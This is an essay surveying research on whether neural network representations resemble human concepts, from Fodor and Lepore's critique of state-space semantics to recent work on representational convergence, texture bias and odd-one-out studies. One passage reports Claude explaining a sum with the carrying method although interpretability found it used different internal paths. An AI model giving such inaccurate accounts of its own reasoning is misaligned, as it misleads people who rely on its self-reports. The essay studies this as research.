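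Fodor and Lepore first attacked this view in 1992, in an argument quoted in Laakso and Cottrell's *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998). They argued that your concept and mine can occupy similar positions in the same space only if our spaces have the same dimensions. But a dimension such as nose width has a meaning too, so we would first have to know that your dimension means the same as mine, which is the problem we started with. The choice of dimensions matters a great deal, because replacing nose width with the weight of the face's owner would make different faces neighbours.

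They also thought the view led to an intolerable holism. If the meaning of each concept depends on its relations to all the others, and nobody can tell whether two people's concepts stand in the same relations, then communication and language learning look impossible. Laakso and Cottrell accepted that meaning depends on relations, but held that these relations can be compared.

### Distances instead of dimensions

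They proposed comparing distances within each network and ignoring the dimensions. To do this, researchers give both networks the same inputs, measure how far apart each pair lies in each activation space, and correlate the two lists of distances. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Pair | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 1 | 2 |
| Dog and car | 4 | 8 |
| Cat and car | 4 | 8 |

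The second network's distances are all twice the first's, so the correlation is 1. The calculation uses only these distances, so the first network could have three units and the second 3,000, and rotating or shifting either space wouldn't change the result. Neuroscientists have used a closely related method, called representational similarity analysis, to compare the brains of people and monkeys, as *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes.

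Laakso and Cottrell tried their method on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. To imitate species with different senses, they encoded the samples in four ways. The "real" encoding gave each sample's brightness at 12 wavelengths as numbers between 0 and 1. The binary encoding wrote each number with eight binary digits, which made 96 inputs, and the Gaussian encoding spread each number over five units. The sequential encoding contained only the sample's position in the list, from 001 to 627, with one input for each digit.

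They trained five networks on each encoding, each with three hidden units and different random starting weights. The distances in networks with the same encoding correlated at more than 0.87. Between networks with different encodings, the correlations were above 0.8 for the real, binary and Gaussian encodings, and somewhat lower when one network used the sequential encoding.

These "species" were less different than they sound. Laakso and Cottrell also compared distances between the raw inputs and found a correlation of nearly 1 between the real and Gaussian encodings, and of about 0.6 between the binary encoding and either of them. Only the sequential encoding was almost unrelated to the others. Even that encoding carried some information about colour, because the list was ordered by colour, with 115 reds followed by 120 yellows and so on.

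In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from one to ten, using only the real and sequential encodings. Networks with one or two units failed to learn. Among the rest, networks with the same encoding had an average correlation of 0.93, whatever their size. Their distances correlated only weakly with those between the raw inputs (0.23 for the real encoding and 0.33 for the sequential one), so the networks had not simply copied their inputs. But the correlation between networks with different encodings was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed to shorter training. They may be right, because Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, describes a later version of the study, comparing the rank order of the distances, in which all networks with at least three hidden units arranged the colours similarly.

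So the number of units hardly matters, at least for this task, but the evidence about different senses is more mixed. The networks also had more in common than two strangers do, because they all learned the same five colour labels. That alone encourages a network to put samples of the same colour close together. But training on the same task doesn't guarantee a match. Shea cites work by Michael Dawson and colleagues in which networks trained this way arranged their inputs quite differently.

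### Swapping dog and cat

Laakso and Cottrell knew which point belonged to which input. Suppose instead that someone has lost the labels for the second network in the table. She has three points, two of them 2 apart and both 8 away from the third. She can work out that the third point is the car. But swapping "dog" and "cat" leaves every distance the same, so she can't tell from the distances alone which of the other two points is the dog.

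Adding more points usually makes it easier to identify the right labels. If we add a wolf that is at distance 1 from the dog, 1.5 from the cat and 4 from the car in the first network, and at twice those distances in the second, the correlation with the right labels is still 1. Swapping "dog" and "cat" lowers it to 0.98. The right labels now fit better, but only slightly, and a researcher who had tried only the wrong ones would probably have accepted them. In 2002, Robert Goldstone and Brian Rogosky presented a method that looks for the best match between two concept systems without being given any pairs in advance. Muttenthaler and colleagues also cite later work suggesting that everyday concepts are related in ways that make such matching possible.

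However, even a unique best match would not determine what the points represent. Three points with distances of 1, 4 and 4 between them could represent three towns as easily as a dog, a cat and a car. By 1998, Churchland held that a point's content depends on both its position relative to other contentful points and its causal relations to stable features of the environment. The causal relations rule out the towns. Fodor and Lepore replied that if causal relations can give some representations their content, Churchland needs to explain why they don't do so for all of them. If dogs cause the activation that means *dog*, the activation's position in the space may not be needed to explain its meaning.

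One possible reason is that causes alone leave too many candidate readings, as with the horse in poor light. It would help to know that the state the horse causes lies among those that dogs usually cause. But position would then only help to choose between readings already identified from causes, which is a smaller role than Churchland had in mind.

### What you know about Nebraska

Fodor and Lepore objected in 1999 mainly that Laakso and Cottrell had answered the wrong question. The dimensions of an activation space are units, or neurons in a brain, while the dimensions of a semantic space are properties such as hardness or animacy. Fodor and Lepore thought that a way to compare brains with different numbers of neurons would be interesting, as is the question of how valves and transistors can both be amplifiers, but that neither has much to do with meaning.

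How can people with different beliefs share a concept? You may think that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, while I have never heard of Guadalajara. If a concept's content depends on everything a person believes about its object, we have different concepts of Nebraska. This is the problem of collateral information. This difference seems harmless, but others don't. Suppose we agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but you believe that they are more animate than turtles and about as abstract as numbers. Then it is doubtful that your concept of a rock is much like mine.

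Laakso and Cottrell's measure could detect such a difference, because your rocks would lie closer to your animals and numbers than my rocks do to mine. The correlation between our distances would fall, but the method doesn't specify how far it can fall before we no longer share the concept. Their experiments don't help with this, since every network learned from the same collection of colours. Calvo Garzón (2003), in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge*, argues that Churchland cannot use these simulations to answer Fodor and Lepore. According to Shea, Calvo Garzón adds that networks trained on different samples, or on the same samples in a different order, would almost certainly arrange their points differently.

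Fodor and Lepore also doubted that similar meanings would be good enough. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma. Somebody who wants a diamond will not be satisfied with an imitation. Similarity also causes problems when words combine into sentences. "Cat" is similar in meaning to "leopard" because both are felines, and a leopard is similar to an explosion because both are dangerous, but cats are not much like explosions. Things are always similar in some respect, and the respect can change from one comparison to the next. Similarities between meanings would therefore be a poor basis for the rules that Davidson wanted for building up the meanings of sentences.

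In his reply, Shea uses distances only to find clusters of activations. He then assigns each cluster a content by asking what its samples have in common that matters to the network's task. A network with three hidden units and one with ten can both have a cluster for red samples. On this account, the two clusters have exactly the same content, even if one lies next to the cluster for yellow and the other next to the cluster for purple. If two networks learned to give the same outputs for the same samples, a high score on Laakso and Cottrell's test is good evidence that their clusters share contents, but the contents could also match when the score is low.

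Shea's account answers much of the objection. Extra beliefs need not change what a cluster represents, and Shea can say that two contents are the same instead of merely similar. But distances no longer form part of the meaning, so the account loses much of what was distinctive about state-space semantics. The colour example is also easier because people chose the five colours as the networks' outputs. Shea expects his account to extend to other tasks, but it would be much harder to say which shared property matters when the task is to predict the next word.

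### Do large models converge?

Modern networks allow a test on a scale that was impossible in 1998. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that different networks are becoming more alike in how they represent data. As vision models and language models grow, they measure the distances between things in increasingly similar ways, even though one kind receives images and the other text. The paper suggests that the models are heading towards a shared statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

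To compare an image model with a language model, researchers use images paired with texts. One measure is the overlap between nearest neighbours. For each pair, researchers find the ten images closest to its image in the image model and the ten texts closest to its text in the language model. If three pairs appear in both lists, the score is 0.3, and they average this score over all pairs. Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare how each model arranges the whole set of items.

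Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of these scores rise with a model's size even when the representations being compared are unrelated. When a layer has many dimensions relative to the number of inputs, CKA gives unrelated vectors a positive score by chance. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more layers to compare, so their best match is more likely to be high by chance.

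Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairs, so that each image went with a random text, and calculating the score again. They repeated this many times to find a threshold τ that 95 per cent of the shuffled scores do not exceed. If s is the real score and 1 is the highest possible, then

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A score of 0.5 looks respectable, but if τ is 0.4, the calibrated score is only 0.17. When the reported score is the best match over all layers, they also take the best match in each shuffle.

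They applied this to 1,024 image–text pairs and 204 combinations of a vision model and a language model. The table shows the correlation between each similarity measure and the language model's performance.

| Measure | What it compares | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | The overall arrangement | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | The overall shape, after fitting one space onto the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
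| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which ten points are closest | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

So most of the evidence for convergence in the overall arrangement disappears, while the evidence from neighbours remains. Gröger and colleagues found the same pattern with video models, provided they were large enough. However, the models agreed only on which items were neighbours, not on how far away those neighbours were.

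These correlations don't measure how similar the models are. A correlation of 0.85 means that better language models tend to share more neighbours with vision models, but it could be that high even if the overlap rose only from 5 to 10 per cent. Gröger and colleagues also caution that similarity has no absolute scale, and that the lack of evidence they report for global convergence doesn't prove that it is absent.

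Their first correction hardly affects Laakso and Cottrell's results, since those networks had at most ten hidden units and hundreds of inputs. The finding about distances matters more, because Laakso and Cottrell proposed that points in two spaces represent the same thing if they stand in the same distance relations, and vision and language models don't clearly agree by that standard. They agree more by a looser standard that considers only neighbours, such as Grindrod's. It is unclear whether this is because the looser standard considers only nearby points or because it ignores exact distances, since the measures in the table differ in both ways. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) tries to separate the two explanations by comparing relations and distances at both short and long range.

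It is also unclear what the models are converging on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what the "Platonic object" is, and that the explanation probably lies partly in the data, not just in the models. Landau and Keren object that a shared structure does not determine what the structure represents. Even if a hundred models gave every photograph the same neighbours, we could not tell from this whether they represent airplanes or shiny tubes.

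### Translating without a dictionary

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attempted the same task as the person who lost her labels, but with a million points instead of three. They trained a translator called vec2vec to convert one embedding model's vector for a passage into another model's. The training data had a million vectors from each model, but no passage was represented in both sets.

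During training, a second network learns to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to produce vectors that the second network mistakes for real ones. The translator is also trained to preserve the relations between pairs of vectors, and to return a vector to where it started after translating it into the other space and back. When Jha and colleagues removed any one of several components, the translator almost never found the right text.

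To test a translation, they found which of 8,192 real vectors in the target space was nearest to it and checked whether that vector came from the same text. They also recorded the rank of the right vector, which would average about 4,096 with random guessing. The table shows some of the results. CLIP was trained partly on images, and the others are text models.

| From | To | Average cosine with the right vector | Right vector is the closest | Average rank |
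|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | GTR | 0.80 | 99% | 1.2 |
| GTE | GTR | 0.75 | 91% | 2.6 |
| CLIP | Granite | 0.74 | 72% | 4.5 |
| Granite | CLIP | 0.78 | 35% | 227 |
| GTE | CLIP | 0.62 | 0% | 3,233 |

Cosine similarity alone would be misleading. An older matching method scored 0.70 from GTE to GTR, not far below vec2vec's 0.75, but it hardly ever found the right text.

The impressive results between text models show that the relations within each space can be enough to work out which point goes with which. Three points are too few for this, and the translator needed a great many. With 10,000 vectors from GTE instead of a million, it found the right text 1 per cent of the time, and with 50,000 it did so 81 per cent of the time. Training is also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs.

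They describe their results as support for a "strong" Platonic hypothesis that networks with the same objective and type of data converge so closely that one can learn to translate between them without examples. This is compatible with Gröger and colleagues' findings, which concern models with different types of data. The translator learned from questions and Wikipedia text, and it did much worse on medical records. Except with one pair of closely related models, it found the right record between 1 and 60 per cent of the time.

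Jha and colleagues could often recover information about the original texts from the translated vectors. For some pairs of models, another language model judged that the reconstructed text revealed something about as many as 80 per cent of a sample of company emails. So the translation preserves much of what the texts are about. But this doesn't show how either model understands them, since the vector for a passage about whales could be translated exactly even if both models treat whales as fish.

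### Natural abstractions

Some researchers expect convergence to extend well beyond today's models. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth works on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the structure of the world makes certain concepts useful to almost any system that learns about it. For example, a gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but its temperature and pressure are enough to predict most of its effects on other things. Any learner with limited memory would therefore have a reason to represent temperature, whatever its design.

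In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth uses the hypothesis to explain why he disagrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. If it is right, researchers can translate most human concepts accurately into a powerful AI's internal terms, and the translations won't be extremely long. Wentworth thinks Yudkowsky basically rejects this. He cites Yudkowsky's claim that an AI does not have "thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". If that is true, Wentworth argues, interpretability can offer only rough correlations that fail in new situations, and even an AI that tried to follow instructions could not represent what they mean. He gives Yudkowsky's view a probability of perhaps 10 to 20 per cent.

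A comment on the post, which another commenter treats as Yudkowsky's own, takes a milder position. According to the comment, an AI might well have a recognisable concept of an electron, because electrons are part of the environment it has to predict. Its concepts should differ more from ours when they concern possible actions, and more still when they depend on the thinker's own workings. For example, people call something "easy to understand" when understanding it takes them little effort, but an AI might have no such thing as effort and might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them. Another commenter replies that an AI may still need such concepts to predict people, since what people do depends on what they value and find easy.

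The evidence from current models fits both the natural abstraction hypothesis and the milder view. Vision and language models share neighbours for pictures and their accompanying texts, which are mostly about things in the environment. Neither Gröger and colleagues nor Jha and colleagues tested concepts that depend on a model's own workings. The models could also agree because they all learned from human choices, since people took the photographs, wrote the texts and decided which belonged together.

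### Two models and a person

Two models can have similar representations without either one matching a person's. Suppose that two models represent sea animals mainly by their outlines, while a person who knows some biology compares them by how closely they are related. The distances between the animals might be as follows.

| Pair | First model | Second model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whale and shark | 1 | 2 | 4 |
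| Whale and cow | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Shark and cow | 4 | 8 | 4 |

The models have a correlation of 1 with each other and −0.5 with the person. Adding a hundred more models that judge by outline would make the agreement among models look more impressive without raising their correlation with the person. If we asked her to judge by outline too, she might agree with them completely, so the comparison also depends on what we ask her.

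Models tend to have similar designs, similar training objectives and much of the same data from the internet, which people don't share. Any of these could lead them to the same non-human way of sorting things. Their representations may also be similar because the world favours one way of representing it. But human concepts would match theirs only if human brains also represent the world that way, which is a further assumption.

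*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review of comparisons between language models and brain activity, derives predictions from this assumption. If better models approach an ideal representation of reality that brains share, then larger models should match brain activity more closely than smaller ones. So should models trained on a wider range of tasks, and models that learn from both images and text. Tests of such predictions on people do not always give the expected result. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that better object-recognition models often match human judgements less well.

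## Where do the representations of models and people differ?

A network's judgements can differ from a person's for three reasons, which a single similarity score can't distinguish. The network may lack a distinction that people make, or rely on one that people don't notice. It may represent the same things in a different form, so that the items closest together aren't the ones people would group. Or it may represent them much as people do but use those representations differently. A human label leads readers to expect a match in all three respects. If a researcher labels a direction "animal", readers will expect it to respond to animals, a lizard to lie closer to a dog than to a lemon, and the network to infer that an animal in a picture is alive.

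### Words for smells and movements

People learn what a flower is partly by smelling and picking flowers, which a language model can't do. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) examines how much language alone conveys. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rated about 4,400 words on 18 scales, following the same instructions as the people whose ratings psychologists had already collected. Seven scales measure properties that aren't tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to picture. Six measure how much people experience the thing through a given sense, and five measure how much they experience it by moving a given part of the body, such as the foot or the torso.

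People disagree about such ratings too, so the researchers took the agreement between one person and another as their baseline. The table counts the cases in which they found no clear evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. (Four models and seven scales make 28 cases, and so on.)

| Scales | Cases in which the model did as well as a person |
|---|---|
| Not about a sense or movement | 16 of 28 |
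| Senses | 4 of 24 |
| Movements | 2 of 20 |

All six cases in the last two rows come from GPT-4. When Xu and colleagues compared how similar the words were to each other, the drop in the match between models and people depended on which company made the model. For the two GPT models, the match was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the general scales, but about 0.21 lower for movements. For Google's two models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both senses and movements.

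These are differences between ratings, so they don't show what a model lacks inside. A model might represent that people smell flowers and still give an inaccurate rating. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this. They trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, further on human ratings of English words. This raised the correlation between the word similarities in the model's ratings and those in people's ratings from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised it to 0.58 for English. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the match for movements also rose, from 0.105 to 0.345.

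GPT-4o-mini improved in another language and on scales it had never practised, which it would not have done if it had merely memorised ratings for particular words. It must already have had the relevant information, or enough related information to work it out. Wu and colleagues describe the change as a reorganisation of the model's representations. But OpenAI doesn't publish the model's activations, so they could examine only its ratings. The training may just have taught the model to use numbers from 0 to 5 to express what it already represented. That would also explain why training on similar material in question-and-answer form improved the ratings much less.

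Other evidence suggests that models can learn much about human concepts from text. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) examined the representations that language models form when they infer a concept from examples. Although the models had learned from text alone, these representations predicted human judgements well and matched patterns of brain activity. Xu and colleagues also cite studies in which people born with limited vision responded to colour concepts much as sighted people do. So a lack of direct experience does not by itself show that a system lacks a concept. However, five of the Xu study's scales concern movements that text-trained models have never made.

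### A cat with an elephant's skin

The best-known difference in image recognition is that standard networks rely more on texture than people do, and less on shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People nearly always answered "cat", while standard networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, usually answered "elephant". In ordinary photographs, shape and texture lead to the same answer because cats normally have cat fur, so a researcher could easily label a direction in a network's representations "cat" when "cat fur" would be more accurate.

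Geirhos and colleagues then trained a network on photographs repainted in random styles, which made texture useless. This network relied much more on shape, so the preference for texture came largely from the training pictures. Later and larger networks, such as Google's ViT-22B, also classify by shape far more often, though still less often than people. The early networks may have represented the cat's outline but given it too little weight. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) found that a network of that generation was sensitive to whether things were round, boxy or tube-shaped.

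In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Jenelle Feather and colleagues looked for different inputs that a network treats as the same. They adjusted noise until it produced nearly the same activations in a late layer of the network as a natural image or sound. The network put both in the same category, but people mostly couldn't recognise the artificial version, and other networks often couldn't either. Networks can therefore agree about ordinary photographs but differ in which changes to an image they ignore.

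Ordinary photographs are very unlikely to include these metamers by chance, so a label can work well for photographs even if it fails on metamers. Those failures matter more where someone might tamper with the input. Feather and colleagues also found that networks trained to withstand small deliberate changes to their inputs produced metamers that were more recognisable to people.

### Cages among the animals

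Psychologists often study how people mentally organize objects by showing them three pictures and asking which is the odd one out. Mahner and colleagues used 4.7 million such answers about 1,854 objects. They also wanted answers from VGG-16, but this image classifier can't answer questions, so they derived odd-one-out choices from its activation vectors. For each set of three pictures, they computed the dot product of the vectors for every pair. They treated the pair with the highest dot product as belonging together and the third picture as the odd one out.

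Predicting the choices from a short list of properties took 68 properties for people and 70 for the network. Two experts who didn't know which list a property came from classified each one as mainly about meaning, such as "food-related", mainly about appearance, such as "green", or a mixture of the two. Most of the human properties concerned meaning, while many more of the network's concerned appearance or a mixture.

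Differences in weighting can matter even if two systems represent exactly the same properties. In an invented example, an orange is food and round, a banana is only food, and a basketball is only round. A shared property adds 2 to a pair's similarity if the system weights it heavily and 1 if it doesn't.

| Pair | Food weighted heavily | Roundness weighted heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Orange and banana | 2 | 1 |
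| Orange and basketball | 1 | 2 |
| Banana and basketball | 0 | 0 |

Mahner and colleagues found that people and VGG-16 relied on different properties for a sizeable share of the odd-one-out choices on which they agreed. Replacing one object can reveal such a difference. For example, two systems may both pick the chair from a set that includes a chair and a banana, but when a basketball replaces the chair, one picks the basketball and the other picks the banana.

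The network's properties also looked easier to understand than they were. Twelve people labelled each property by looking at the images that scored highest on it, and the labels met the usual standards of interpretability research. Heat maps showed that the relevant parts of a picture raised the score, and an image generator told to maximise a property produced pictures that fitted the label. Changing the colour, shape or background of a picture mostly had the expected effect.

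Mahner and colleagues compared each of the network's properties with the most similar human one and found mismatches. For the property that people had linked with animals, the network gave very low scores to some pictures of animals and high scores to cages, mesh and natural objects. A property labelled as string-like also covered things that were not string-like, perhaps because they were thin and curvy. These pictures are actual examples of the problem Räz raised with a hypothetical "airplane" unit that might really respond to shiny tubes.

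The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people answered a question and could draw on everything they know about oranges, whereas the researchers calculated the network's choices from activations that it uses to name objects. Mahner and colleagues leave open the possibility that people also rely mostly on appearance when they recognise an object at a glance. The difference in tasks might explain why the network's list contains more colours and shapes, but "animal" still isn't a good label for something that includes cages.

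Models that can read instructions can answer odd-one-out questions directly. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million such answers about objects from ChatGPT-3.5, which received descriptions, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which received images. They summarised the answers with 66 properties that people could interpret and that grouped the objects much as human answers do. The properties also matched activity in brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and places. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' representations share fundamental similarities with human ones but are not identical to them.

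This comes much closer to people than VGG-16 did, but the 66 properties summarise answers and may not correspond to features inside the models. A model might also have learned from text how people sort things and use that knowledge only when asked to compare objects.

### Robins and penguins

Most people consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, though they agree that both are birds. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer et al., 2025) compared more than 40 language models, ranging from 300 million to 72 billion weights, with classic studies from the 1970s in which people rated how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories. The researchers grouped each model's vectors for the items into clusters and measured their agreement with the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, an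 older model with 340 million weights, reached 0.60 and did as well as models a hundred times its size.

The models matched people much less closely on which items were good examples of a category. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's vector was to the vector for its category's name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared the results with people's ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most of the models that generate text. It was even lower in the layers that separated the categories best than in the input layer. In these models, the distance from the category's name is therefore a poor guide to what people consider typical, although a probe might find that information elsewhere in the vector. The ratings also date from the 1970s, and what people consider typical clothing or furniture may have changed since then.

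Shani and colleagues draw a larger conclusion, that models compress information efficiently while people accept some inefficiency to keep more of the meaning. They score a set of categories by adding two quantities, where a lower total is better:

score = complexity + spread

Spread is the average squared distance of the items from the centre of their category. Complexity is the number of bits that the category provides about which item it is. For N items in categories of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on,

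complexity = log₂N − (n₁ log₂n₁ + n₂ log₂n₂ + …) / N

By this measure, the models' clusters were better than the human categories for every number of clusters tested. But a hypothetical model could place a robin at 0 on a line, a sparrow at 1, a penguin at 4 and a seal at 5.

| Categories | Complexity | Spread | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin and sparrow; penguin and seal | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
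| Robin, sparrow and penguin; seal | 0.81 | 2.17 | 2.98 |

People get a worse score for classifying the penguin as a bird. The formula needs distances, which the 1970s ratings don't include, so the human categories apparently have to be scored with distances from a model. The clustering method looks for groups with a small spread in the model's space, so it would have been surprising if the human categories had scored better. The result shows that people don't group things by distance in that space, but it is only weak evidence that human concepts are inefficient.

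Research on colour words supports this doubt. Imel and Zaslavsky report in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs* that human colour-naming systems come close to the best possible balance between simplicity and informativeness, on a measure designed to assess that balance. They had language models learn random naming systems from examples and pass them on repeatedly. The systems became more efficient, as they do with people, but only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the wide range of solutions found in human languages, while the other models settled on simple systems. So whether people look wasteful next to models depends on what a measure counts as a loss.

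### If dogs are daxable, are corgis?

A model's inferences from categories may look more human than the distances between its vectors. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2025) tested such inferences with invented properties. They asked models, for example, whether corgis are daxable, given that dogs are. Nobody can know the answer from experience, because "daxable" doesn't mean anything. A model that relied only on a hierarchy of categories should answer "yes" for every kind of dog and "no" for everything else.

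Rodriguez and colleagues tested four models with 2 to 9 billion weights on 4,032 pairs of categories. The models gave the answer that fits the hierarchy 79 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the model and how the researchers chose the pairs. The models were also more inclined to say "yes" if the two things were similar. This inclination had a correlation of 0.59 to 0.68 with similarity as measured by people's odd-one-out choices. The researchers compare this with a 1998 study by Steven Sloman, in which people were more willing to extend a property of birds to robins than to penguins. Rodriguez and colleagues collected no human answers of their own, and Sloman didn't ask about pairs such as birds and bats, so it is unclear whether similarity would mislead people in the cases where it misled the models.

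The researchers then looked for a part of the models' activations that represents whether one thing is a kind of another. To test a candidate, they copied that part from a question about birds and robins into one about birds and orchids. If it carries the right information, the answer about orchids should change from "no" to "yes". The best candidates worked in 80 to 85 per cent of the test cases for the pairs chosen with human similarity judgements. On only dissimilar members of a category and similar non-members, such as penguins and bees for "bird", the success rate fell to between 63 and 67 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

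The part of the activations that one might naturally label "is a kind of" also reflects how similar the two things are. How strongly it does so depends on how similarity is measured. With a measure based on the contexts in which words occur, success fell by only 3 to 5 percentage points, so the conclusion that hierarchy and similarity are "fundamentally entangled" in these models is less well supported for that measure than for the other. If people also let similarity influence what they infer from a category, the label would be misleading about people too.

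### Adding 36 and 59

Differences in use are easier to see in arithmetic, because everybody agrees on the right answer. Language models place the days of the week on a circle, and *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, 2025) found that three open models represented whole numbers up to 99 in a similar way, along a helix. One part of the representation grows steadily with the number, like the height of a spiral staircase. Other parts turn in circles, including one that completes a turn every 10 numbers and another every 100.

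Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles. On the circle for 10, each step is 36 degrees. The number 36 ends in 6, so it is at 6 × 36 = 216 degrees, and 59 ends in 9, so it is at 9 × 36 = 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is a full turn plus 180 degrees. The number 5 is at 180 degrees, so the answer ends in 5. On the circle for 100, each step is 3.6 degrees, and the same calculation gives 342 degrees, the position of 95. A perfectly precise model would need only the circle for 100, but neighbouring numbers are so close together on it that the circle for 10 is a useful check.

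Each position on a circle is a pair of numbers, a cosine and a sine, and a network can add angles by multiplying and subtracting these:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a model's activations with points on the fitted helix and found that the model could still do many of the sums. People count around a circle in a similar way when they work out that five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, but hardly anybody adds 36 and 59 this way. A probe trained to detect whether a number is above 50 would probably succeed by using the part of the helix that rises steadily with the number. The label "size of the number" would then be correct but would leave out the circles.

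Lindsey and colleagues examined the same sum, 36 + 59, in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found one path that estimated the answer roughly and another that worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate puts the answer between 91 and 99, and the other path shows that it ends in 5, only 95 is left. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. That method works, but the researchers found no sign that Claude had used it. Claude probably learned to explain sums from people's explanations and learned to do them separately, while predicting text.

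People also estimate, and their accounts of how they solved a problem aren't always accurate. But a person who writes out the carried 1 uses it. If researchers had started from Claude's explanation and used a probe to look for a feature that represents the carried 1, they might have found one, since a carry can be calculated from the two numbers. They might then have wrongly concluded that the model adds by carrying.

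In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz consider mixtures like this one an important difference between models and people. They think that features, stored facts and compact procedures inside a model can each support a kind of understanding. But a model also uses several quite different mechanisms at once for the same task, while a person would be more likely to rely on one method that they can state. So a label can describe one mechanism correctly and still explain only part of the answer. If researchers disabled the path for the last digit, Claude might still give an answer close to 95. Researchers who looked only at sums like 30 + 40 might not notice that the path exists.

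### When is a human label misleading?

The label "animal" is wrong for some ordinary pictures. Anyone who used that property to find animals in photographs would mistakenly flag empty cages and miss some animals. The standard checks didn't reveal this because they focus on the highest-scoring pictures, or on whether those pictures score high for the expected reason. A better check is to look for the inputs on which people and the network disagree most, as Mahner and colleagues did, but this requires human judgements about many inputs.

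Differences in form often matter less. If a model has a direction that separates birds from everything else, the label "bird" is correct even if the model places penguins no further from the centre of the category than robins. The label becomes misleading when someone infers more from the scores, for example that a low score means the model represents something as a poor example of a bird. The same applies to the helix, because "larger than" correctly describes one part of it.

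A difference in use is harder to notice, because the label can be right about every input. The carried 1 is an example, and so is "is a kind of" if a reader takes it to mean that the model applies a rule without exceptions. A human concept includes the inferences that people draw from it, so such a label implies too much even when nobody can find a picture or a text that it gets wrong. Researchers can detect the difference only by intervening and checking the consequences, including some on which people and the model might differ. For a safety researcher, this is probably the most serious of the three problems. A feature that correctly detects deception in a text is of little use for predicting behaviour if the model's own deceptive answers depend on something else.

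### People disagree too

All these comparisons treat people as the standard, but people often disagree with one another. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) measured this disagreement in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, using three kinds of odd-one-out questions. One kind used pictures from very different categories, another used pictures from a single category, and the third tested whether people noticed a category boundary. The researchers also tried to train vision models to agree with people. They adjusted one large model to fit human answers, used it to generate answers for many more pictures, and then trained other models on those answers.

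The table shows how often models gave the most common human answer before and after this training, and how reliable people's answers were. Guessing would match the most common answer 33 per cent of the time.

| Pictures | Models before | Models after | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| From very different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| From one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| At a category boundary | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

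The untrained models did worst with very different categories, and one of them did hardly better than guessing. It placed lizards close to some plants and fruits, apparently because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After training, it placed lizards closer to other animals. The models also became less certain about the questions that took people longest to answer. In 32 of 40 tests, they were better than before at recognising a new category from a single example, so the training was useful for more than imitating people.

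The trained models score higher than people in two of the rows, but a model can do this just by giving the most popular answer. Suppose that 60 per cent of people pick one picture and 40 per cent pick another. Two people chosen at random then agree 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), but a model that always picks the popular picture matches the majority every time. Similarly, a rater who stays close to the average will agree fairly well with everybody. This probably explains why, in the study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with individual people about how positive a word is more than they agreed with each other.

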